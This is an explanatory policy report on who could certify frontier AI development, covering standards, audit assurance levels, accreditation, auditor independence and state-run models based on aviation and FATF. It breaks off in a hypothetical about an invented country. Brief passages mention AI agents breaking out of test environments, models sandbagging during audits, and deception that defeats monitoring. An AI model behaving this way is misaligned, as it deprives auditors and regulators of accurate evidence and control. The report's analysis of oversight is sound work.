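# Who Should Certify Frontier AI Development: Intergovernmental, Multistakeholder and Hybrid Bodies

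## What an international certifier would do, and the three ways to build one

An international certifier of frontier AI would set standards for how companies train, test, secure and release the most capable AI models, and would formally declare which companies meet them. As of early December 2026, no international body has the power to do this, but the idea has backers. Leaders took it up in a September 2026 call, AI companies are planning their own standards authority, and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to reach an agreement on AI safety in 2027.

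Backers of an international certifier disagree about who should decide whether a company trains and tests a powerful model acceptably, and on whose authority. Cyprus Mail reported in *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026) that Burnham holds that elected governments must shape the technology's future. But companies own the models and employ many of the people who know how to test them, and a bad model could hurt people anywhere, including in countries with no AI industry.

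### Standards, certificates and accreditation

Frontier AI here means the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, able to pose serious risks to public safety. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) defines it slightly differently, as general-purpose models trained on broad data and capable enough to endanger public safety. That definition does not require a model to be among the best of its time, which matters because a model can drop out of the leading group and still be just as dangerous. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that recent open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, perform about as well on cyber tasks as the closed frontier models of four to seven months earlier.

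Development practices are what a developer does to train, test, secure and release a model, not the properties of the finished model. A standard is a written requirement that an assessor can check. Certification is a formal statement, by a body other than the developer, that the developer has met a stated standard. Accreditation is the approval and supervision of the organisations that assess developers and issue certificates.

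Cars show how these fit together. The US road-safety agency puts dummies in cars, runs the cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards, as ABC News described in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A limit on how hard the dummy's head may hit the dashboard is a standard. If an outside laboratory crashed the car and declared in writing that the head stayed within the limit, that would be certification. If a further body had first examined the laboratory's equipment and staff, and could strike it off for sloppy work, that would be accreditation. Britain has a body for this last job, the UK Accreditation Service, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, suggest that it could approve firms that evaluate AI for critical infrastructure. (They write "certify", but they are describing approval of the assessors.)

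Certification would be weaker evidence of safety for an AI model than for a car. Engineers know fairly well which designs protect a passenger. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that AISI told Burnham in a letter that current AI safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems. A developer could earn a certificate by meeting every requirement of a standard written today and still build a model that gets around its safeguards.

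### Certifying a model, a developer or a state

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) list the jobs an international body might take on. They group certification with audits, evaluations and licences under monitoring compliance. Setting standards, helping countries apply them, and controlling inputs such as compute (the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run models) are separate jobs. One organisation could do all of them, or several could divide them. At the time, the researchers found some early standard-setting by ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, but little oversight or certification.

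A certifier also has to choose what it examines. It could examine the finished model, as with the car on the test track. This is the most familiar approach and the closest to what government testers do now, but it may come too late, because a certificate issued at release can't prevent harm from a model still being tested. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) have broken out of test environments and accessed government systems. It lists controls on training and on internal deployment (a company's in-house use of a model) among the gaps in British rules.

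Certifying a developer's practices covers that earlier period. The assessor looks at how the company isolates its test environments, who can halt a training run, and what staff do after a bad result. This requires access to people and records that companies guard closely. A careful company can still produce a dangerous model, so a practice certificate complements model testing but cannot replace it.

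Trager and colleagues propose certifying states instead. Their International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify that a jurisdiction regulates its civilian developers to an agreed minimum standard. Military and intelligence systems would be excluded. National regulators would oversee the firms, so a country with frontier developers would not have to let foreign inspectors into them, and local regulators could respond quickly to a violation. A state without its own inspectors could ask the IAIO to monitor firms on its behalf. The drawback is that one certificate covers every developer in the country, so other countries could not tell from it whether the regulator was lax with a favoured company.

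### Three kinds of body

The organisation can take one of three forms, whatever it certifies. They differ in who the members are, who votes, and what gives the decisions force.

| | Members | Who votes | What gives decisions force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental | States | Representatives of governments | Agreements between states, carried out through national law |
| Multistakeholder | Companies, civil society, technical experts, sometimes governments | Those groups, usually through a board | Contracts, customers who insist on the certificate, reputation |
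| Hybrid | States and other groups | States on some matters, with a binding say for other groups on others | National law for some decisions, contracts or market pressure for others |

A body's type depends mainly on who can vote. Many intergovernmental organisations consult companies and campaigners, but consultation alone does not make them hybrids. States would set up the IAIO, and Trager and colleagues want its board to include people from the technical and civil society communities alongside frontier and non-frontier states. The IAIO would be a hybrid if those people could vote, and intergovernmental if they could only advise. Ho and colleagues leave the choice open, proposing an Advanced AI Governance Organization that could be "intergovernmental or multi-stakeholder". A body in which only companies vote is a self-regulatory organisation and fits none of the three rows. It belongs with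 the non-state bodies only in that governments do not run it.

An international body can rarely coerce anyone itself, so its certificates usually get their force from someone else's law or money. Under the IAIO plan, states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could stop exporting specialised chips to those jurisdictions. Trager and colleagues call this conditional market access. They add an option under which a state must write these bans into its own law to keep its certificate. States are normally tempted to leave enforcement to one another, but under this option a state that did so would lose its own certificate.

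### Why national rules may not be enough

The simplest argument for acting internationally is that people can use models from outside their national regulator's jurisdiction, either by sending requests to a model running in another country or by downloading an open one. Building a frontier model takes enormous computing power, but using one takes little, so Trager and colleagues expect actors in many states to gain access to dangerous capabilities. Ho and colleagues conclude that national regulation may fail to manage the risks even inside the state that adopts it.

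Recent events are consistent with the worry but don't prove it. The Jakarta Post reported in *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) that separate AI-assisted cyberattacks had hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British ministry. But investigators had not established who attacked the British ministry, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Nothing yet ties these attacks to poor practice at a particular developer, which is what a certificate would address.

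Competition is another reason for an international certifier. Governments that expect economic or military gains from AI have a motive to regulate lightly, and companies that fear a rival have a motive to cut testing short. A common minimum standard would let both be careful without falling behind, provided the main rivals accept it, most importantly the United States and China.

Countries that write separate rules may also duplicate work by each demanding their own tests of the same model, and Ho and colleagues warn that inconsistent regulation could slow development and discourage exports. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Anthropic stopped British officials from reviewing its Claude Mythos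 5.1 model, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The White House dropped the request after 17 days. An agreed certificate could settle whose tests count and who tests first. But a government that would not let a close ally test first may not defer to an international body either.

### The case for waiting

Some of the sceptics' best arguments come from the proposals themselves. Ho and colleagues expected that rapid progress would make it hard for an international organisation to write standards that keep up, and they were unsure how to persuade states to join. AISI has since provided an example of the first problem. It spent five months designing, building and securing a test called Zero Energy, in which a model attacks the simulated network of a fictional company. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours, the first time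 AISI used the test, The Jakarta Post reported in December 2026. The network had no human defenders and the model had none of its usual safeguards, so the result does not measure what an ordinary user could do with the released product. But after one use, the test could no longer measure the limit of what models can do, and a committee of dozens of states could easily need longer than five months to agree on a replacement.

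Trager and colleagues accept part of this. They would apply common rules only once states agree on minimum standards. They treat agreeing on the organisation's structure as a separate task, which they think negotiators could finish within six months of a summit. They would also let a small group of states start and admit others later. This seems a reasonable answer on timing, because the sceptics' point is a strong objection to fixing technical thresholds in a treaty but a much weaker one to agreeing who may set and revise them. As Trager and colleagues acknowledge, a state might still use the monitoring organisation to gain access to another country's technology.

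The other objection is that an international body would slow useful work. President Donald Trump has made winning the AI race with China a national priority and wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, Associated Press reported. An approval step would delay developers inside the system but not those outside it. This objection is strong if China or the United States stays out, but if the main competitors all accept the same step, the delay gives none of them an advantage. Trump's position has moved a little. His AI task force said in October that developers must report security incidents, according to Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, though that is a national duty and a long way from accepting outside certification.

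### Who examines frontier models now

Two national institutes do the work closest to a certifier's. AISI, which the British government set up in 2023, tests models for dangerous capabilities and potential misuse, often before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way. Several other national institutes, including one in the United States, use its open-source testing software, Inspect, so the institutes increasingly share a method, though they have no shared authority. In its work on Zero Energy, AISI reached a finding about what two models can do, but it did not certify that OpenAI had met a standard.

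AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. It relies on voluntary agreements, and what happened in September showed how much those depend on Washington. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* quotes the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as saying after access resumed that a country reliant on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The Commons committee lists the lack of statutory access and of independent verification of companies' safety claims among the gaps it wants the government to close.

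The American counterpart, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget. In November 2026, ABC News reported that it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two unnamed former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political influence over its findings, while others think closeness to the White House could bring it money and attention. Companies cooperate voluntarily here too, and the White House did not publish the testing framework it finalised in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

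CAISSI also draws on industry for its tools. It worked with Scale AI on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses, as FedScoop reported in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The questions stay private so that models cannot learn the answers in training. Such partnerships give a small agency skills it lacks, but they also make it partly dependent on industry.

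Britain wants to build on this position internationally. On 30 November Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" among the G20 countries. One of its four guardrails is that independent experts can check how developers manage risk, but it does not specify who appoints the experts or what happens after a bad result. AISI is to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

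### Six criteria for comparing the bodies

Six criteria guide the rest of the comparison. Expertise is the ability to examine a frontier model or a developer's practices without relying on the developer's own account. Speed is how soon a standard covers a new danger after it appears, and after Zero Energy a standard that takes years looks close to useless. Legitimacy depends on whether the people a decision binds or endangers had a fair part in making it, including people in states with no frontier developer. Adding members usually improves legitimacy but slows decisions.

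A certifier is independent if neither the companies it examines nor a government with a stake in their success can alter the result. The usual fear is capture, in which the parties a rule-making body is meant to oversee come to control it, but the complaints about CAISSI concern pressure from a government. A certifier's power to enforce depends on what a developer or state loses by failing the assessment or never applying, which could be sales, chips, or nothing.

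Accountability for human rights involves people who may never have heard of the certifier. If a developer follows a certified practice that violates someone's rights, that person needs to know whether the developer, the assessor, the certifier or the state must answer for it, and where to complain.

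## How a certificate is made: standards, assessment, accreditation and consequences

A certificate depends on the standard, the assessment, the supervision of assessors, and the consequences for a developer that fails. A bad mistake in any one of these can make the certificate worthless, even if the rest are done well.

### Turning a requirement into a standard

Suppose a standard requires developers to test a model for dangerous cyber capability before releasing it. An assessor could not check compliance with this wording, because a developer could ask the model three easy questions about hacking and claim to have complied. The standard has to specify which version of the model the developer tests, what tools, how much computing power and how many attempts the model gets, and what result counts as a pass. It also has to define release, for example by saying whether giving the model to a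 thousand of the company's own engineers counts.

The criterion could be a limit on capability, failing any model that can break into a simulated company network without help. This is easy to check, but a limit based on AISI's Zero Energy test would already fail GPT-6.2 Astra and probably most of its successors. The alternative is to test the safeguards, passing a capable model if skilled testers, given a fixed time with the version ordinary users see, cannot get it to help with an attack. Developers of the leading models could realistically meet that criterion, but the certificate would then cover only the safeguarded product. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that a thief who steals a model's weights (its internal parameters) can run it without the company's safeguards.

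Roberts and Ziosi's *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* examines whether traditional standards bodies, such as ISO and IEC, are suited to writing such a standard. The two Oxford researchers interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, including people who wrote standards in the established bodies, people who worked for competing organisations such as industry consortia, and people who used standards in government or business. They included outsiders because people who write standards have an interest in writing more of them. One interviewee said that to some standards writers "everything looks like a nail that needs to be hammered by the ISO". The researchers focused on a single case, fairness and bias in large language models.

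Interviewees thought well of the established bodies' reputation and procedures, and 45 countries participate in the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI. But an ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months to develop. Fast-track procedures are still slow compared with the pace of AI development, and their lighter scrutiny makes capture by companies easier. Participation is also unequal. One interviewee contrasted experts whom large technology companies pay to spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five hours. Some said that companies place their people on several national committees, which multiplies their influence because each country has one vote. Efforts to include more people had slowed the work further, because newcomers reopened points that others had nearly settled.

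Roberts and Ziosi conclude that traditional standards bodies should write higher-level standards for "trailing-edge" problems, where good practice is well established. They should leave "leading-edge" technical problems to quicker organisations, such as AI safety institutes and industry consortia, and partner with them. In the cyber example, an ISO standard could require testing before release, an independent repeat of the tests and a named person with power to stop the launch. An institute such as AISI would maintain the test tasks and the pass mark, and replace a task once models could solve it.

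The researchers do not claim that their case generalises, and parts of it transfer better than others. Countries disagree about what fairness is, and one interviewee noted that a standard built on an American rule of thumb for detecting discrimination would be illegal to use in Britain. This objection matters less for cyber testing, because whether a model broke into a network is a matter of fact. The objection about speed matters more. The proposed division of labour also leaves much of the real power with whoever maintains the tasks and the pass mark, and an industry consortium in that position could make a demanding standard easy to meet.

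### What the assessor needs to see

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels depend mostly on the assessor's access. With black-box access, an assessor can send the model queries and read its answers. White-box access lets the assessor examine the model's internal workings, and gray-box access gives a partial view of them.

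| Level | Duration | Main access | What the audit could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Deliberate concealment, undisclosed models, abilities that take skill to bring out | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Months | Gray-box access, samples of training and testing logs, decision records, staff interviews | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
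| 3 | Several years | White-box access to all models, records of computing use, authority to examine any decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | All of this, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has anticipated | Several million dollars a year |

For the cyber requirement, a level 1 assessor might spend three weeks running private hacking tasks with the safety filters off, then report finding no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of attack. This finding is useful but limited to what three weeks of testing could reveal. The model might have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The assessor would also largely have to take the company's word that it ran its own tests before the launch.

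At level 2, the assessor would repeat a sample of the company's tests, examine the model's internals for signs of sandbagging, and confirm that the model on sale is the one the company tested. The assessor would also read the decision records and interview the staff who approved the launch to check whether the testing came first. Since the requirement covers a development practice as well as a model, level 2 looks like the minimum for certifying compliance.

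Developers have good reason to worry about leaks. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting auditors work on company premises or inside locked-down digital environments, as companies already do when a potential buyer inspects their books. Anthropic and AISI have tested a system that lets both sides protect their secrets during an evaluation, but only on small models not in commercial use. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

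Level 1 is achievable now. In January 2026 the researchers expected level 2 to become practical by the middle of the year, with enough investment, and considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain. Several of them work for evaluation organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, that could gain work if audits became compulsory.

This is a serious problem for an international certifier, because an audit at level 1 or 2 assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor. Allies might accept that assumption about each other's companies, but the United States and China probably would not. Brundage and colleagues think verifying an agreement between those two countries may require level 4. Brundage and colleagues also know of no outside testing of Chinese models before deployment. Chinese restrictions on moving data abroad and American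 export controls could hinder a foreign auditor.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

Companies can already have their management of AI certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. The standard sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews through which an organisation controls its AI work. It does not certify that any model is safe. In the cyber example, the auditor would ask whether the developer has a procedure for assessing cyber risk and who is in charge of it, and would check records to see whether staff followed it, but would not test the model's hacking ability. A developer whose procedure counts very few capabilities as dangerous could follow it faithfully and pass.

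There is still a case for certifying the organisation. Some of the Oxford interviewees pointed out that language models change so often that a certificate for one might soon lose its value. A company's procedures change more slowly. Some companies have begun to use ISO/IEC 42001 (Roberts and Ziosi cite Anthropic), but interviewees said that few organisations adopt international AI standards.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, applies to the bodies that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. It adds AI-specific requirements to ISO's general rules for certifiers of management systems, including what auditors must know about AI and how much time an audit needs. The general rules already bar auditors from deciding whether to certify organizations they audited. The added requirements should exclude auditors who know nothing about AI, but the audit still covers only the management system and doesn't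 test the model.

### What the certificate covers and when it lapses

A certificate for the cyber requirement should state exactly what the assessor examined. Brundage and colleagues recommend listing the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model, and stating the assurance level in every public audit summary. Without these details, people will read "certified" as "safe", even though the assessor may have found only that one version, with one set of filters, resisted attacks for a few weeks.

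The researchers want certificates to expire after a fixed period or lapse automatically when something important changes. Further training, a weaker safety filter or a serious incident would be obvious reasons to reopen the cyber certificate. But the model can also become more dangerous without any change to its parameters, for example if a developer lets it work longer on each task or sets many copies to work together. An outside researcher might also find a prompting method that brings out hacking skills the assessor missed, in which case the certificate was wrong from the start.

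Nobody has yet agreed how large a change to a model should trigger a new assessment. Reassessing after every small update would overwhelm assessors, but developers left to decide for themselves would be tempted to call most updates small. Automated tools such as stampr-AI could help. It queries a model from outside and looks for changes in its characteristic "fingerprint", so an assessor need not wait for the company to report an update. This can show that a model has changed, but someone still has to test whether it has become, for example, better at hacking.

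Illinois's 2026 AI safety law requires developers to publish a new transparency report before they deploy a substantially modified frontier model (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), but the independent audit is annual. A developer could release several models between audits, and customers would be using them all before the auditor checked how the developer had tested them.

### Who supervises the assessors

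Forest certification assigns standard-setting, assessment and accreditation to separate organizations. The Forest Stewardship Council, a non-profit whose members vote in separate chambers, sets standards for responsible forest management. More than forty certification bodies assess forest managers and timber companies against these standards and issue the certificates. A single accreditor, Assurance Services International, supervises the certification bodies and can suspend one that does poor work. This system can grow quickly because new certification bodies can enter the market as demand rises. But companies choose and pay their own certification body, so each body has an incentive to avoid being known as the strictest. The accreditor has to counteract this incentive, but it can observe only a sample of audits.

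In both aviation and shipping, the same organisation sets the standards and audits states. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well states oversee aviation, and the International Maritime Organization audits how well they carry out their duties under its shipping treaties. A state can't look for a more lenient auditor, because there is only one. The organisation can also use audit findings to fix a badly written rule. However, the organisation audits its own members, and no accreditor supervises its auditors. Trager and colleagues' proposed IAIO, which would certify states, is close to this model.

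Frontier AI has too few developers to need forty certification bodies. With that many, developers could easily shop around, and each body would do too few audits to build up experience. But a single assessor would be a single point of failure, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues want a broad pool of auditors. They estimate that the specialised organisations employ only a few hundred full-time staff in total. A few assessors under one strict accreditor seems the most workable arrangement for a field that small.

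The researchers model their accreditor on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after Enron and other accounting scandals to supervise the auditors of listed companies. Their "auditor of auditors" for AI would be a non-profit that sets auditing standards, inspects audits and revokes the accreditation of auditors who fall short. The government would have final approval of its standards. The researchers accept that passing the necessary laws will take time and would rely on pressure from customers, investors and insurers until then.

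California has taken a smaller step. Under the law set out in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a state agency must create a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, auditors must register before selling or conducting audits of the AI controls a company needs to comply with state law. They must list their credentials, name the standards they apply and explain why their methods are reliable. Anyone can report misconduct. The agency can remove an auditor who breaks the rules, but must first give notice and a chance to fix the problem.

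Registration falls some way short of accreditation. Auditors must ensure that their staff are competent, but the law does not require the agency to test this before registering an auditor. The registry must state that registration is not an endorsement. Licensed accountants can meet many of the requirements by following their own profession's rules. Usefully, audit reports must disclose their limitations, including anything within the audit's scope that the auditor did not assess and any important gaps in access. A reader of a cyber audit could then see whether the auditor tested the model with its safety filters off.

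### Who pays, and who chooses

Philanthropists and the AI companies themselves pay for most outside assessment today, according to Brundage and colleagues. Fees should not depend on the result, but that rule isn't enough, because an auditor who hopes for next year's contract or early access to the next model still has a reason to be lenient.

Auditor shopping makes this worse. Suppose a model completes a simulated attack once in twenty attempts. One auditor might call that a dangerous capability and another might call it a fluke, and a company that can choose its auditor will prefer the second. Contracts between developers and evaluators are usually confidential and individually negotiated, and sometimes the public didn't learn who the evaluator was. Standard contract terms would limit shopping by fixing the auditor's access and right to report in advance. A detailed pass criterion would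 limit it further by leaving the auditor less to decide.

A rule of thumb in financial auditing is that a firm should worry about its independence if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that specialist AI auditors could stay below that limit, because there are so few frontier developers, and suggest that it may have to be higher. Many AI experts also own shares in AI companies, so excluding all shareholders might leave too few qualified auditors. The researchers would instead bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit and have everyone else on the team disclose theirs.

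The Californian law deals with some of these conflicts. Auditors may not assess their own work, look for a job with the client during the audit, or assign anyone who was materially responsible for the subject of the audit while working for the client in the previous 12 months. A reasonable fee from the client does not in itself count as a conflict. An earlier draft would have stopped auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit, but the final version has no such ban, so an auditor could start discussing a job with the client the day after finishing.

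Brundage and colleagues list other possible sources of funding for audits: insurers, funds run by regulators, large business customers and a levy on the industry. They find insurers attractive because an insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk, but they say the evidence is too thin to recommend any model yet. Insurers have been asking governments whether they may exclude AI risks from their policies, which suggests they are reluctant to take on this role. For an international certifier, a levy looks more promising, provided the accreditor also assigns the auditors. Otherwise a developer could still choose a lenient auditor and have the rest of the industry pay for it.

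### Public or private assessors

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein et al., 2024) compares nine regimes for overseeing high-risk industries to work out who should evaluate advanced AI. It recommends that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical evaluations, especially those with gray-box or white-box access, and that private auditors do other work under public oversight. Its reasons are the risks of advanced AI, the sensitivity of the information, and the high cost of checking companies' claims. All three apply to cyber testing. A thorough assessor would learn both how to attack a network and how the developer protects its model, and might need classified knowledge of real attacks to judge the results.

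Brundage and colleagues would rely mainly on private organisations, both commercial and non-profit, because they worry that governments lack the expertise, capacity and agility to do all the auditing themselves. They think government involvement will probably be necessary at level 4, but they would give accredited private auditors gray-box access at level 2. The two groups therefore disagree most clearly about what kind of audit the cyber requirement needs.

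Private assessors have a financial advantage over public ones. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of public employees for auditing, as in nuclear safety. CAISSI's whole annual budget would pay for only a few level 3 audits at the prices Brundage and colleagues give. Private firms can also offer salaries closer to those of AI companies. Public assessors are also not always independent, as the September dispute over AISI's access showed.

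On balance, Stein and colleagues have the better argument about cyber testing. A private auditor that misses a dangerous capability may lose a client or its accreditation, but the public bears most of the damage. Governments are also unlikely to share classified attack methods with a firm paid by developers. Private auditors are better suited to checking decision records and management procedures, which resembles the audits companies already buy. A certifier could have a public institute run the attack tests and a private auditor verify that the company followed its own release procedure.

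### What happens to a developer that fails

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) notes that California and New York had already passed frontier AI laws built on the same template, but neither of those laws requires an audit. The Illinois law, SB 315, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later.

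The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the law and examines its internal controls, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted version, and give the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The audit produces a report, not a certificate, so the company doesn't need to pass before it releases a model.

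Large developers also partly set their own standard. Each must publish a framework that defines its thresholds for catastrophic risk, and the law then obliges the company to follow it. Auditing against such a framework is much closer to ISO/IEC 42001 certification than to a crash test. For cyber capability, for example, the auditor can check that the company ran the tests it promised, but may have no agreed outside measure of whether those tests were hard enough.

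The penalties are small. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that only the attorney general can enforce the law, and that fines are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million fine is about the price of a single level 2 audit, and 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that must have one. Publication may therefore put more pressure on developers than the fine, since customers, investors and journalists can read the findings. Cooley also warns companies that the findings could become evidence in investigations and lawsuits, which gives developers more reason to take the audit seriously but also a reason to keep its scope narrow.

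A government could reward certified developers instead. An early version of California's SB 813 would have protected developers from civil claims for harm caused by a model if a private body designated by the attorney general had certified it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). This would have been a much stronger incentive than the Illinois fines, but if the certifier was careless, people harmed by the model would have borne the loss. The bill changed substantially before Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2026. The announcement from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, describes a voluntary framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems.

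Customers can also give a certificate force by refusing to buy without one. This works best where a few large buyers dominate a market and can impose conditions on their suppliers. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that it will work as well for AI, because many different industries buy the same general-purpose models. They expect law to be more effective. In the European Union, for example, a company that follows the official European standards will be presumed to comply with the AI Act.

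The harsher the consequences of losing a certificate, the more reason a developer has to lobby for easy test tasks or hide a bad result, especially if it would be shut out of a market worth billions. Audits at levels 1 and 2 are poor at catching deliberate concealment, so a certifier that can bar developers from a market needs deeper access than one that can only publish a critical report.

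## Bodies run by states

Only governments can stop goods at a border or make a sale illegal, so a certifier needs the support of states to shut a careless developer out of a market. This is the main argument for letting states run the certifier. The most detailed plan of this kind is the International AI Organization (IAIO), which would certify how well states regulate their developers. Trager and colleagues based it largely on aviation, shipping and efforts against money laundering. Politicians sometimes compare AI with nuclear energy instead, which suggests a rather different organisation.

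### What a certified state would have to do

IAIO standards would apply to governments, so they would mostly describe what a regulator must do. In the version Trager and colleagues sketch, a developer would need a licence for each large training project. Before starting, it would tell its national regulator how it planned to train the model, on what data and on which hardware. The developer or an outside assessor would then evaluate the risks, and the regulator would need the technical means to check that the training ran on the declared hardware.

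The company would also need a licence, which would depend on its security and its record of following the rules. Any data centre with more than about 1,000 specialised chips would need a licence too. Its operator could not sell computing power to unlicensed developers, and would have to account for the chips it bought and report customers who trained frontier models. A developer that ignored the rules would therefore struggle to find a data centre where it could train its models.

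The project licence would apply above a set amount of computation. Trager and colleagues gave 10²⁴ operations as an example, which was low even in 2023. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts GPT-4, which OpenAI released that year, at 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twenty times the example. The Illinois law starts at 10²⁶. Trager and colleagues expect the threshold to change because better algorithms get more capability out of the same computation. The power to revise the threshold therefore matters more than its initial value in the founding agreement. A body that needed every member's consent for each revision would soon be enforcing an obsolete threshold.

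Trager and colleagues also want countries to make developers liable for harm. They suggest that the IAIO could track who owns AI chips and where the chips are. With that record, its auditors could notice a large data centre that a national regulator had not reported.

### Why it would audit regulators and not companies

An inspector who checks how a company trains its models may learn enough to help a competitor build one. Trager and colleagues think such leaks would be likely if an international body inspected the leading firms directly. Under their plan, the IAIO would instead review the work of the national regulator, which would have access to the company's secrets but wouldn't pass them on.

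States would also keep some freedom over how they meet a standard. One might create a single AI agency while another divides the work among existing regulators. The IAIO's certificates would take effect through import and export laws that each country passes, so the scheme would not need a treaty that gives the IAIO powers over its members.

The IAIO would learn about a developer only through a regulator that may want the developer to succeed. The regulator could submit tidy records of tests it never checked, and an auditor who cannot inspect the company on site would struggle to detect this.

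### Aviation, shipping and money laundering

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with more than 190 member states, publishes the results of its audits of national oversight but cannot ground planes. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) enforces ICAO's standards by making its own assessment of whether other countries' oversight meets them. If a country fails, the FAA can bar its airlines from operating in the United States. Because the FAA assesses countries rather than individual airlines, a careful airline can lose its US routes if its home regulator is weak.

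Other large markets do something similar. China accepts foreign crew licences only if they meet ICAO's minimum standards, and the European Union has a comparable rule. A country whose airlines want to fly to these markets has to meet at least some of the standards, even if its government disagrees with them.

Trager and colleagues point out that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when governments agreed to create ICAO, to 23 in 2019, although far more people were flying. The drop is weak evidence that ICAO itself made flying safer, because aircraft and navigation improved greatly over those 75 years and 1944 was a year of world war. The researchers, who interviewed a senior British aviation safety official, attribute much of the direct effect on safety to the national regulators, airlines and airports that apply the standards.

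The International Maritime Organization (IMO) cannot enforce its audit findings either, so port authorities do it. They can detain ships from a state that falls short or refuse them entry. Ships from other countries risk costly inspections and delays if they deal with that state's ports, which gives their owners a reason to avoid those ports. AI certification could work the same way if software companies stood to lose customers by building on models from uncertified countries.

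The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up to combat money laundering, examines whether a country has the right laws and whether its authorities apply them effectively. It judges effectiveness against 11 "immediate outcomes" and puts countries with weak controls on a "grey" or "black" list. Trager and colleagues expect the IAIO to assess outcomes in a similar way. Assessing outcomes seems essential for AI, because a country could have a sound licensing law but a regulator that approves applications without reviewing them.

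By 2022, 76% of countries complied with FATF's 40 recommendations, up from 36% in 2012. Repeated evaluation and public lists probably contributed to this large change in national laws. Whether money laundering declined is much less clear because it is hard to measure, as Trager and colleagues acknowledge. An AI organisation would have the same problem, since a growing number of certified states would not show that models had become safer.

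AI products are also harder to stop than planes or ships. A plane has to land somewhere, and an official can refuse it permission. A company can offer its model to foreign customers over the internet, or another company can build the model into a product without telling buyers whose it is. Trager and colleagues accept that export controls would have to develop further before they worked well for software. Until then, an import ban would probably catch large companies that declare their suppliers and miss many smaller ones.

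### One state from audit to exclusion

Velmora is an invented country with one frontier developer. It joins the IAIO, passes a licensing law and sets up a regulator. When the auditors arrive two years later, they rate Velmora well on its laws, which contain everything the standard requires, but badly on outcomes. The regulator has six technical staff, has approved every project within a week, and has never repeated any of the developer's tests.

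The auditors read the regulator's files and interview its staff but never enter the developer's offices. From this they can tell that Velmora's government would not know if the developer's latest model were dangerous, but they cannot tell whether it is.

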